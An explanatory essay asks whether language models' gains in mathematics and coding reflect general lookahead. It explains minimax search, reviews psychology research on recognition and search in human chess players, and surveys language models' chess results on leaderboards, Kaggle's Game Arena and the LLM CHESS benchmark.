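# Do reasoning gains in language models carry over to tasks that need lookahead?

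## Lookahead, pattern recognition and what transfer would mean

Lookahead means working out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. A chess player looks ahead when she considers how her opponent would respond to a capture, and a programmer looks ahead when he considers what a change in one file would break in another. Large language models have become very good at mathematics and coding, which seem to require a lot of lookahead. Their results have been less consistent in games, where the need for lookahead is most obvious. Researchers don't yet know whether the gains in mathematics and coding reflect a general ability to plan, which should also improve results in games.

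The gains are large. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In August an internal OpenAI model had produced new results on ten open problems for about $2,000 of computation, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code. OpenAI's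 agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail at 75% of the harder coding jobs among them, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Scores on games have moved in jumps. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one of its 2026 models, gives results for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0% on the mathematics and 7.8% on the environments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored lower on the mathematics, at 73.2%, but about four times as high on the environments, at 30.2%. Astra then scored 97.6% on the mathematics and 99.9% on the environments. Part of that jump may come from the harness, the software that shows a model the task and carries out its actions, because OpenAI changed two of its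 settings when running Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, a model can do well in mathematics and very poorly in an unfamiliar game, and its successor can then do well in both.

### A game tree with two moves

A position is the full state of a game at one moment. In chess, it includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details such as castling rights. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and the reply to it make two plies. Each legal move leads to a new position, which leads to several more, and these branching future positions form the search tree. Its depth is how many plies ahead a player looks, and its breadth is how many moves the player considers at each position.

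With thirty legal moves at every turn, two plies produce 900 lines of play and four produce 810,000, so nobody can search a whole game of chess to the end. The player has to stop somewhere and score the position reached with a heuristic evaluation, a quick estimate made without looking any further. The crudest is a count of the pieces on each side. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research, recounts how Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess split the choice of a move into search and evaluation. Shannon also distinguished programs that search all moves to roughly the same depth from programs that follow up only the promising ones.

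Suppose that a player has two moves, A and B, and that the opponent has two answers to each. Positive numbers favour the player.

| Move | Estimate right after the move | After one answer | After the other answer | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | +4 | −5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Move A might win a knight but leave the queen open to a trap, while move B is a quiet improvement. A myopic player looks only at the position right after each move, compares +3 for A with +1 for B, and plays A. Minimax values a move by assuming that each side will then choose what is best for itself. The opponent chooses the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth min(−5, +4) = −5 and B is worth min(0, +2) = 0. The player chooses the move with the highest value, max(−5, 0) = 0, and plays B. In a deeper tree, the same calculation starts from the last positions and works back to the present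 one, alternating between the minimum and the maximum.

Whether B is the right move depends on how deep the player searches and how they estimate positions. If the answer worth −5 let the player give checkmate on the following ply, the opponent would choose the other answer instead. A would then be worth +4 and beat B, but a player who stopped after two plies would miss this. Minimax also doesn't require examining every branch. A player who has already found that B is worth 0 can drop A on seeing the answer worth −5, because the opponent's other options cannot make A any better than that. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leaves a small tree when the player happens to examine good moves early.

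### When recognition resembles lookahead

Pattern recognition means choosing an action because the situation resembles known ones, without working out what follows. It can produce moves that pay off only several plies later. In one well-known chess finish, White moves the queen to g8, next to a black king in the corner. A knight on h6 protects the queen, so a black rook has to capture it. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own pieces block the king's escape. A player who knows the pattern gives up the queen on sight, while one who has never seen it can find the same move by considering the capture and then looking for a check. An observer can't tell from the move alone which method the player used.

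A small change to the position can distinguish a player who works through the line from one who goes by overall resemblance. With a black queen on e7, guarding f7, the combination fails because Black takes the knight and White has given up a queen for nothing. Only the player who goes by resemblance still makes the sacrifice.

One altered position is weak evidence, though, because a learner given enough examples can learn that exception and dozens of others while still matching positions to known cases. A better experiment would keep a whole type of combination out of the training material and then test for it. A learner that relies only on recognition should fail the test even when the combination is only three plies long. If the learner looks ahead, it should succeed when the tree is small and do worse as the tree grows deeper or wider, whether or not the position looks familiar. Varying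 familiarity and depth separately, and measuring how errors change, would therefore help distinguish lookahead from recognition.

The line between pattern recognition and lookahead is also blurred. A rule about one square in one corner may generalize to the opposite corner, then to other pieces, then to any attack in which some defender could capture the piece that gives mate. A rule that broad accomplishes much of what lookahead does. How broad a rule must be to count as lookahead is partly a matter of definition, but people can measure how far the ability generalizes to new cases.

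Human calculation often falls in that middle ground. *Reasoning is not search* describes how a chess player found a combination with little time left. The player had to move a rook out of a bishop's way, but most rook moves let White give a queen check and then retreat a bishop to shut down the attack. Three squares prevented this, and one of those still let White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop. The player chose to sacrifice the rook and went on to give checkmate. According to the essay, this involved strikingly little tree search; the player looked for constraints and then for moves that satisfied them, whereas chess programs examine vastly more positions. A commenter objected that alpha-beta pruning with good move ordering also leaves very little tree. By the definition of lookahead given above, the player plainly was looking ahead, since a specific reply ruled out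 each rejected move, and the constraints kept the tree small. A short list of examined positions is therefore poor evidence that a player, human or artificial, has not looked ahead.

Strong chess moves are poor evidence of lookahead. Ciancarini and Pareschi point to 2024 work by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on positions annotated by a chess engine and reached grandmaster-level play with no explicit search during games. Yet chess research has mostly measured moves. Of the 84 groups of recent studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi classified, 63 deal with the choice of an action, 24 with calculation or search, and 17 with longer-range planning. Losing is also poor evidence that a model can't look ahead. A conventional chess program stores the board exactly, but a language model has to keep track of it from text. If it misplaces a bishop, it may correctly work out the consequences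 of the wrong position. Of the 28 groups of studies on language models, 18 test whether the model's moves are legal or its picture of the board is consistent.

### Reasoning models and playing strength

Most of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The reward depends on the result, so the model can reach it by trying out branches in the trace, by recalling a similar problem, or by some mixture. This method needs answers that a machine can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains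 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation group METR tried tasks that rest on judgement, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A program can easily check who won a game of chess, so a lack of checkable answers cannot explain uneven results in games, although developers still have to choose to train on games.

Researchers commonly report playing strength as an Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game is

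E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player rated 1700 who meets one rated 1500 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, which comes to 76 points from a hundred games. Only the gap enters the formula, so 2700 against 2500 gives the same prediction. It follows that a rating computed purely from games among language models has no fixed relation to human ratings until some of those models play opponents from the human scale. A rating also summarises results and nothing else. A player who recognises thousands of patterns and a player who calculates well can have the same one.

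### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that reasoning gains transfer to games may mean only that models that do better in mathematics also tend to do better in games. The evidence for this is a table of many models' results on many tests. Epoch AI, a research group, uses such data to build its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability. Such a table can support a prediction, but it is weak evidence about causes, because two models usually differ in size, training data, training tasks and harness all at once. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both mathematics and ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pre-training (the initial learning from large amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment together, so we can't tell from the two scores whether the better mathematics helped with the ARC-AGI-3 environments at all. Claude Opus 5 was behind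 Sol on one test and ahead on the other, which shows how little a handful of models can establish.

In research on learning, transfer means that training on one kind of task causes improvement on another. Psychologists have long studied it in people, including whether chess lessons help children at school. Transfer is near if the tasks are similar, as with chess and a variant that shuffles the starting position, and far if they are not, as with algebra and an unfamiliar board game. Researchers have to intervene to test for transfer. For example, they can train one copy of a model on mathematics and another for just as long on something unrelated, then have both play the board game. If the copy trained on mathematics plays better, the mathematics training caused the difference, but it remains uncertain what the model learned from it. Practice on hard problems could teach a model to write longer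 traces, reread the rules, or check that a move is legal before making it, and any of those habits would help it win games without adding any lookahead.

The most ambitious claim is that mathematics and games draw on the same internal process, which explores both the steps of a proof and the moves of a game. Scores cannot establish this, and training experiments can provide only indirect evidence. Direct evidence comes from examining the network itself. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess program, and found internal signals about future moves that affected the move it chose. To support the claim for language models, researchers would have to find such a process at work in one kind of task, disable it, and see performance drop in the other kind as well. Reasoning traces are easier to obtain but less reliable, since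 they may omit some of what led to the answer. OpenAI notes that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, which leaves less text to examine.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a developer adds both mathematics and games to its training, scores on the two will rise together even if training on one does not help with the other. A model might also use one process for both and still lose at chess because it fails to track where the pieces are. A steady correlation is enough to predict the next model's game results from its mathematics results, provided that developers keep training in much the same way. Predicting performance on a long task that no developer has trained for requires evidence that training carries over, or that the model has a process general enough to apply there.

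## Human players: recognition, search and whether the skill carries over

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether strong chess players look further ahead than weak ones or mainly recognise good moves when they see them. The answer affects how much their skill should carry over to other games, because a general ability to work out consequences should help in many games, while recognising chess positions helps little outside chess.

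### The case for recognition

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move, and recorded how many moves they considered and how far they followed each one. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large differences in either between masters and weaker players. Masters perhaps considered fewer moves, but they considered the right ones, while weaker players spent a long time on the consequences of bad moves. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

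De Groot also showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back correctly. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner, using real middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and boards with the pieces scattered at random. After one look at a real position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's memory for real positions didn't depend on remembering particular games. He recognised four of nine further positions, and recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the rest.

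Chase and Simon used the pauses during rebuilding to work out how the players had stored the board. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because they stood next to each other or one defended the other. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than chance would predict. Chase and Simon treated each quick run of pieces as a chunk, a group that the player remembers as one item. In middle-game positions the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, and more than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, such as chains of pawns. The master also recalled more chunks than the beginner, which the theory had not predicted. One master, who was playing little chess at the time, is weak evidence for a theory, but other researchers have since replicated the finding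 that stronger players form larger chunks several times. They have also found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards.

To explain how remembering positions helps players choose moves, Chase and Simon proposed that some chunks are linked in memory to moves that tend to be good when the chunk is present. Gobet and Simon later extended this idea into template theory, as Chassy and Gobet (2011) describe in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*. In this theory, chunks that a player meets often grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the details that vary from game to game. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. These are rough because they all come from computer simulations of the memory test.

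Chassy and Gobet measured memory of chess openings more directly, by recording the ply at which players first left the published lines in 76,562 games from 2008. Stronger players stayed in known lines for longer, and Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge compiled search, because other people worked out the lines over decades and the player only has to learn the result. An opening move can therefore rest on very deep lookahead that the player has never done.

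If chess skill depends mostly on recognition, players with less time to think should play only slightly worse. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, tested this on Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once and so had far less time for each move. They found that he played only slightly below his tournament level. Gobet later added four more matches and reported a median performance of 2682 Elo. The middle half of the results spanned 203.5 points, so his performance varied widely between matches even though the average loss was small.

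Blitz chess gives each player five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. In three samples of blitz tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings, a correlation of 0.9. The gaps between players narrowed in blitz, as expected if slow search normally adds to the stronger player's advantage, and they narrowed less among strong players. The correlation is good evidence that players keep most of their slow-chess skill at high speed. It is weaker evidence that the skill they keep is recognition, because a player who can work out more than others in three minutes can probably also work out more in five seconds.

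### The case for search

David Holding, the main critic of the recognition account, objected to de Groot's sample. Chassy and Gobet explain that most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are about 600 Elo points above the average player. Comparing only strong players can hide how they differ from weaker ones. Later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players searched more, although in some of these studies grandmasters and international masters searched much less than ordinary masters.

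The choice of positions probably explains part of the disagreement. In 2004, Campitelli and Gobet gave players very complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper and examined more positions, with some totals ten times those of earlier studies. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) points out that De Groot had used a single, relatively simple position, and cites a study in which a grandmaster looked up to 40 plies ahead. The averages also vary widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) lists classic figures of 3.6 to 5.4 moves for top players and a later one of 13.8 moves for grandmasters. A grandmaster therefore has no single search depth to compare with a beginner's or a machine's.

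In a 2003 study, Chabris and Hearst compared how often leading grandmasters blundered in slow, rapid and blindfold games. The rapid and blindfold games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco. The rapid games averaged under 30 seconds a move, and the blindfold games were about as fast. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes a move. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst concluded that time to search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. The difference between rapid and blindfold games was not statistically significant, so these players could apparently keep track of a board they couldn't see, though they may have chosen safer moves when blindfolded.

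Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Thinking time fell more than sixfold, but blunders rose by only 36.5%. He argued that blunders should have risen more if search were the key to strong play and the number of positions examined were proportional to time. But a sixfold cut in positions reduces search depth only slightly. Suppose a player considers three moves at every turn. Following all the lines to depth d then takes about 3^d positions, so a player with a sixth of the time loses log 6 / log 3, or about 1.6 plies. Someone who relies on search and has to stop one or two plies sooner might make only modestly more blunders. Gobet's other objection is stronger. Top players also lose games through an accumulation of small errors, which the program's threshold missed.

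In 2012, Moxley and colleagues compared players' first choices with their choices after deliberation, instead of comparing fast and slow games. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, list this work among several studies in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves when they had more time. The benefit to experts suggests that their skill does not lie entirely in their first impression.

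### Recognition inside the search

Both sides accepted that chess players use recognition as well as search. Chase and Simon proposed that players recognise patterns repeatedly during search, in the positions they imagine as well as the one on the board. A player sees a familiar attacking formation, thinks of the move that usually goes with it, imagines the board after that move, and recognises a pattern in the new position. Players use recognition to choose which moves to search and to estimate quickly how good the position is at the end of each line. Working out the reply to a move is still lookahead, even when the reply comes to mind because it is familiar.

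This account also explains why search depth was a poor guide to skill. Familiar patterns automatically suggest good moves, which helps a player search deeper in the time available, but they also supply reliable evaluations, which let the player stop earlier. Gobet built both effects into SEARCH, a computer simulation of a chess player, and found that average depth still rose with skill. In a version with 150,000 chunks, intended to approximate a grandmaster, templates generated 62% of the moves considered during lookahead, smaller chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%. Nobody has measured these percentages in a person. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) adds that templates may help players hold on to imagined positions, which otherwise fade from the mind's eye.

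Campitelli and Gobet proposed that chess experts rely mostly on recognition in simple positions or under time pressure, and search extensively in complex positions when they have enough time. Eluchans and colleagues found similar flexibility outside chess. They gave people phone puzzles in which the player traces a path through a grid to collect every gem without crossing the same point twice. Players can solve some of the puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem, but in others that leads to a dead end and they have to plan up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 people with eight versions of a planning program that differed only in planning depth. For each group of puzzles, the version that best matched people's attempts was the one with the minimum depth needed to solve them.

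If this account is right, experts search efficiently largely because of what they know about their particular game. In an unfamiliar game, they would still know how to search, but they would have to examine many more bad moves and would judge the resulting positions less well.

### Inferring search from moves alone

Thinking aloud is a doubtful measure of search, because people may not notice or mention everything they consider. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated search from players' moves instead. Chess was too complicated for their method, so they used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many to memorise.

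They wrote a program that plays the game as people plausibly might. Its heuristic evaluation counts patterns on the board, such as pieces that could still become part of a line of four, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. The program then builds a search tree by extending the sequence of moves that currently looks best. For example, if the heuristic values Black's two candidate moves at 2.3 and 1.8, the program takes the first and considers White's replies. If White's best reply leaves Black with only 0.3, the value of the first move drops to 0.3 and the program turns to the second. This is minimax applied to the most promising sequences first, and the program drops branches that look poor.

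The program also imitates human mistakes by adding random noise to its evaluations and by overlooking some of the patterns on the board before each move, as an inattentive player would. Its adjustable settings are the pattern weights, the noise, the rate of overlooked patterns, the size of the tree and the threshold for dropping a branch. The researchers looked for the settings that made the program most often choose the same moves as a particular person. They then measured planning depth as the length in plies of the best line in the fitted program's tree.

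A single bad move is almost no evidence of how deeply a player searched, since the player may have searched too little, overlooked a threat or misjudged the position. Looking at many moves can separate these causes. A player who overlooks things will sometimes miss an immediate win. One who searches too little makes mistakes mainly when the consequences come several plies later. One who gives a pattern the wrong weight makes the same misjudgement every time it appears.

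The program predicted 40.8% of the moves that 40 people made in games it had not been fitted to. Although thinking times and eye movements were not used in the fitting, people tended to think longer in positions where the program built larger trees (an average correlation of 0.35) and to look at squares similar to those it examined (0.54). Observers who knew the game could tell its play from human play only 55.4% of the time. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained neural networks on most of a set of 10.9 million games to see how much better predictions could be. The best network predicted 41.7% of the moves in games held back for testing, so much of the program's error probably comes from randomness in human play. The network still assigned higher probabilities to people's actual moves than the program did, and the differences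 suggested that the program leaves out some features of human play, including habits in the opening and combinations of patterns that people tend to overlook.

Van Opheusden and colleagues studied the effects of practice by having 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. Estimated search depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply from the first session to the last, even though the players were moving faster by the end. Their strength rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 points to deeper search and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, while slightly worse pattern weights lowered strength by about 7. Depth also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile version over their first 100 games. These users started with worse weights than the laboratory players, and their weights improved too.

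In a separate experiment, 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. Their estimated search depth rose with the limit, as expected if the measure tracks real computation, but they did not play better. By the fitted program's estimates, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

The absolute depths are less reliable than the trend. The program best matched people at four to six plies, which is deeper than players report searching. One reason is that it often keeps searching after its decision has settled, whereas people tend to stop. Adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimates, but depth still grows with practice. The program's later plies are also imprecise, because noise accumulates along a line of moves. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that these players searched deeper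 as they improved, and describe the game as relatively simple. Better players were also better at rebuilding the patterns that the program uses for evaluation, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that faster recognition let them evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

### First games, and deciding when to think

Five sessions are a lot of practice compared with a first game. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards or rules. In some, the second player starts with two pieces, and in others, whoever completes a line first loses.

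Collins and colleagues compared people's moves with those of two main programs. The first, a myopic program, scores each possible move by how far it advances the program's own line and blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness in favour of high scores. The second follows the design of van Opheusden and colleagues, with a search about five plies deep and a more refined evaluation. In 1,808 matches between 302 first-time players, the myopic program described the moves better, giving the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper program gave them (geometric mean). It also described play best in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, when few squares were left, deeper programs described the moves about as well as the myopic one.

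Before playing, another 238 people read the rules and estimated who would win and how likely a draw was. The myopic program reproduced these judgements when it played about six imaginary games against itself and averaged the results. It accounted for 81% of the variance in people's estimates, against 65% for the deeper program, and making only its search deeper worsened the fit. These imaginary games complicate the contrast between shallow and deep thinking, because someone who plays a game through in their head follows it to the end but examines only one line at a time and chooses each move myopically.

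The first-time players seem to have searched less deeply than the participants studied by van Opheusden and colleagues, who already searched about five plies deep in their first session. Part of the difference is practice, since a session contained roughly 20 games. The methods also differ, since Collins and colleagues tested which of a few fixed programs fit best, while the earlier study adjusted one program to each person and probably overstated the depth. Together, the two studies don't show that players go from one ply to five over their first 20 games. Both do indicate that people search less at first than they do after practice. The adults who played these new games began with shallow search despite years of experience in planning other things.

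Experienced players also have to decide which positions deserve a search. Russek and colleagues examined this in over 12 million online chess games. For each position they asked the chess program Stockfish for its preferred move after a search of depth 1 and again after one of depth 15. They then scored both moves with the deeper search, as a probability of winning. The difference is the benefit of computation:

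benefit = U(best move after deep search) − U(best move after shallow search),

where U is the winning probability according to the deep search. If taking a pawn looks best at first but wins only 45% of the time, and a quiet defence wins 85%, the benefit is 0.40. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer in positions where searching had a larger benefit. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent on average 6.7 seconds longer on positions with a benefit of 0.40 than on positions with none. In one-minute games the difference was 0.67 seconds. The relation was modestly stronger among better players. A player can't know the benefit before searching, so something visible on the board must indicate that searching may help. Russek and colleagues found that thinking time matched the expected benefit more closely than the true benefit. The expected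 benefit is high when several moves look about equally good and their values are uncertain. Recognition may therefore help players decide whether to look ahead, as well as where to look. Chess experts have had many games in which to learn these signs, which may be quite different in other tasks.

### Does the skill carry over?

Chess skill transfers imperfectly even within chess. Chassy and Gobet describe experiments by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings. When these players had to remember positions or solve problems from openings they didn't play, they performed about one standard deviation of skill below their usual level. Outside her speciality, a grandmaster would still play as well as a master.

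The best-known evidence on whether chess skill transfers beyond chess comes from schoolchildren. Campitelli and colleagues report that Sala and Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis found an overall advantage of 0.34 standard deviations in mathematics, reading and academic performance for children who took chess lessons. They call this small and argue that we should expect little transfer, because chess shares few mental steps with mathematics and fewer with reading. Lessons in anything new may also bring extra attention and enthusiasm, so when the comparison group has only ordinary schooling, some of the advantage may not be specific to chess.

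The Tower of London, a planning task, is closer to chess. A person has to find the moves that turn one arrangement of three balls on three pegs into another. This requires imagining a sequence of moves before making the first, though there is no opponent. Unterrainer and colleagues found in 2006 that chess players did better than others, especially on harder problems. The players also spent much longer planning, so they may simply have been more motivated. In 2011 the same group limited the planning time, and the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant.

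Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 very strong players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age. The players solved 97.6% of the Tower of London problems and the students 72.0%. The table gives the players' advantage in each study, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | Players' mean Elo | Planning time limited? | Players' advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
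| Unterrainer and colleagues, 2006 | 1683 | No | 0.72 | 0.05 to 1.39 |
| Unterrainer and colleagues, 2011 | 1809 | Yes | 0.25 | −0.34 to 0.84 |
| Campitelli and colleagues | 2405 | No | 1.23 | 0.54 to 1.92 |

The 2011 result does not show that the time limit removed the advantage, because the intervals are too wide. The two earlier studies could easily be measuring the same effect. A time limit is also an awkward control, since looking ahead takes time and a test that prevents it can't show who does it well. Campitelli and colleagues did not record how long their participants thought, so their larger difference could still come partly from patience. They used only five problems, and the players solved nearly all of them. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that the Tower of London is too simple to reveal much about planning when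 nobody could examine every possibility, as is usual in chess.

The same players answered 69% of trick questions correctly, compared with 25% for the students, on a set of three that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten comes to mind first. Chess players regularly practice doubting the first move they think of, and a habit of checking could also help on the Tower of London. That transfer would be useful, but it would not mean that the players can search deeper than the students.

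### Selection and training

All three Tower of London studies compared people who already played chess with people who didn't. An advantage for the players could mean that chess had improved their planning, or that good planners are more likely to take up chess and stay with it. There is some evidence for the second possibility, a selection effect. A meta-analysis by Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill, with nearly the same figure for reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed. Campitelli and colleagues cite a higher figure, 0.35, for mathematical ability, but even that would account for only about 12% of the variance in skill. People who are good at mathematics tend to be somewhat better at chess, but the correlation is too weak to predict an individual's results, and it doesn't show which ability, if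 either, causes the other.

Comparing stronger players with weaker ones doesn't show whether chess improves planning. The grandmasters' large advantage on the Tower of London could equally mean that years of chess improve planning or that only the best planners last long enough to become grandmasters. Campitelli and colleagues also found that players chose a larger payment later over a smaller one now about twice as often as the students did (49% against 24%). Chess may teach patience, or patient people may be more likely to enjoy it. They say their design cannot establish which came first.

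The five-session experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues is better evidence of a training effect because it followed the same people as they practised. Selection can't explain why a person's estimated depth was greater in the fifth session than in the first. But the gain was in the game they had practised, where they were also learning to notice the relevant patterns. A test of transfer would need a comparison group, as it does with language models. One group would practise a game that needs lookahead and the other an equally absorbing game that doesn't, then both would play a third game that is new to them. None of the studies described here included such a test, so they don't show whether people can learn to look ahead in general or have to learn it again for each game.

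## How well language models play chess

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, is still one of the better chess players among language models. It continues text instead of chatting, and it writes no reasoning before a move. In mid-November 2026 it was rated 1643 after 118 games on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard where models play each other and chess programs of known strength. The scale approximates human ratings on the website Lichess. Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human of modest strength, is rated 1628.

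Chat models did far worse. GPT-4, from March 2023, rates 6 on the same leaderboard, and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 rates −53. A program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would score about nine points in a hundred games against it. Illegal moves explain much of this poor performance. A second illegal move loses the game, and about one in eight of GPT-4's first attempts was illegal, while the random player makes only legal moves. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, 99.6% of moves were legal.

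The 2023 model reached a rating of 1643 with no written working, so a decent rating isn't evidence that a model wrote out any lookahead. No model playing without reasoning has matched that rating since. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, rates 645 with its reasoning switched off. Written reasoning helps many of the newer models a great deal. At high effort, a setting that allows long working, GPT-5.1 goes from 487 to 1430 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 175 to 1010. Some of the gain comes from making fewer illegal moves. Opus 4.5 made 90.1% of its moves legally without reasoning and 96.2% with it.

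### The Kaggle tournaments

Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition. Eight general-purpose models played knockout matches of up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, called the play "woeful" but also a huge step forward from a couple of years earlier. Most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. The openings usually made sense, presumably because the models' training data included so much about them, and the serious errors came later.

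In the game McShane annotates from the final, o3 left its queen where a bishop could take it. Four moves later, Grok 4 took a pawn with its queen, and o3's knight then attacked Grok 4's king and queen at once. Each model lost its queen within three plies of its mistake. A player who examined the opponent's possible checks and captures before moving would have avoided both losses. It is unclear from the moves whether the models skipped that step or did it with the wrong position in mind.

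A knockout with so few games is weak evidence of which model is best, so Kaggle based its ranking on many more games played off screen. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying there were more than 40 per pair, with text input only, no tools and no program to check that moves were legal.

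By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes their play to pattern recognition and "intuition", which reduce the number of moves to search. As evidence, Google cites the models' written thoughts, which mention piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A model can use these terms of heuristic evaluation without considering any of the opponent's replies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the time that all the models still played at a weak amateur level, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Gemini 3 Models Achieve Top Chess Leaderboard Rankings*.

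### LLM CHESS

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested more than 50 models in two stages. In the first, each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. On its turn, the model could get the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had no record of earlier moves. It lost the game if it gave three invalid answers to one request or used up ten exchanges without moving. The game was a draw after 100 moves by each side.

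Only reasoning models scored above 50%. On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games, compared with 0.7% for other models. These averages cover 44 models and exclude those that scored zero, whose losses all came from invalid answers. The only model to win every game was o3 at medium effort.

The models lost mostly by failing to follow instructions, and rarely by checkmate. The random player checkmated the non-reasoning models in 2.8% of games and never checkmated a reasoning model. Failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models'. GPT-4o had no such failures, but it drew 90% of its games and won only 3.3%. Its games averaged 195 plies, close to the limit of 200. It could keep making legal moves throughout a long game, but it rarely forced checkmate, even against an opponent that moved at random.

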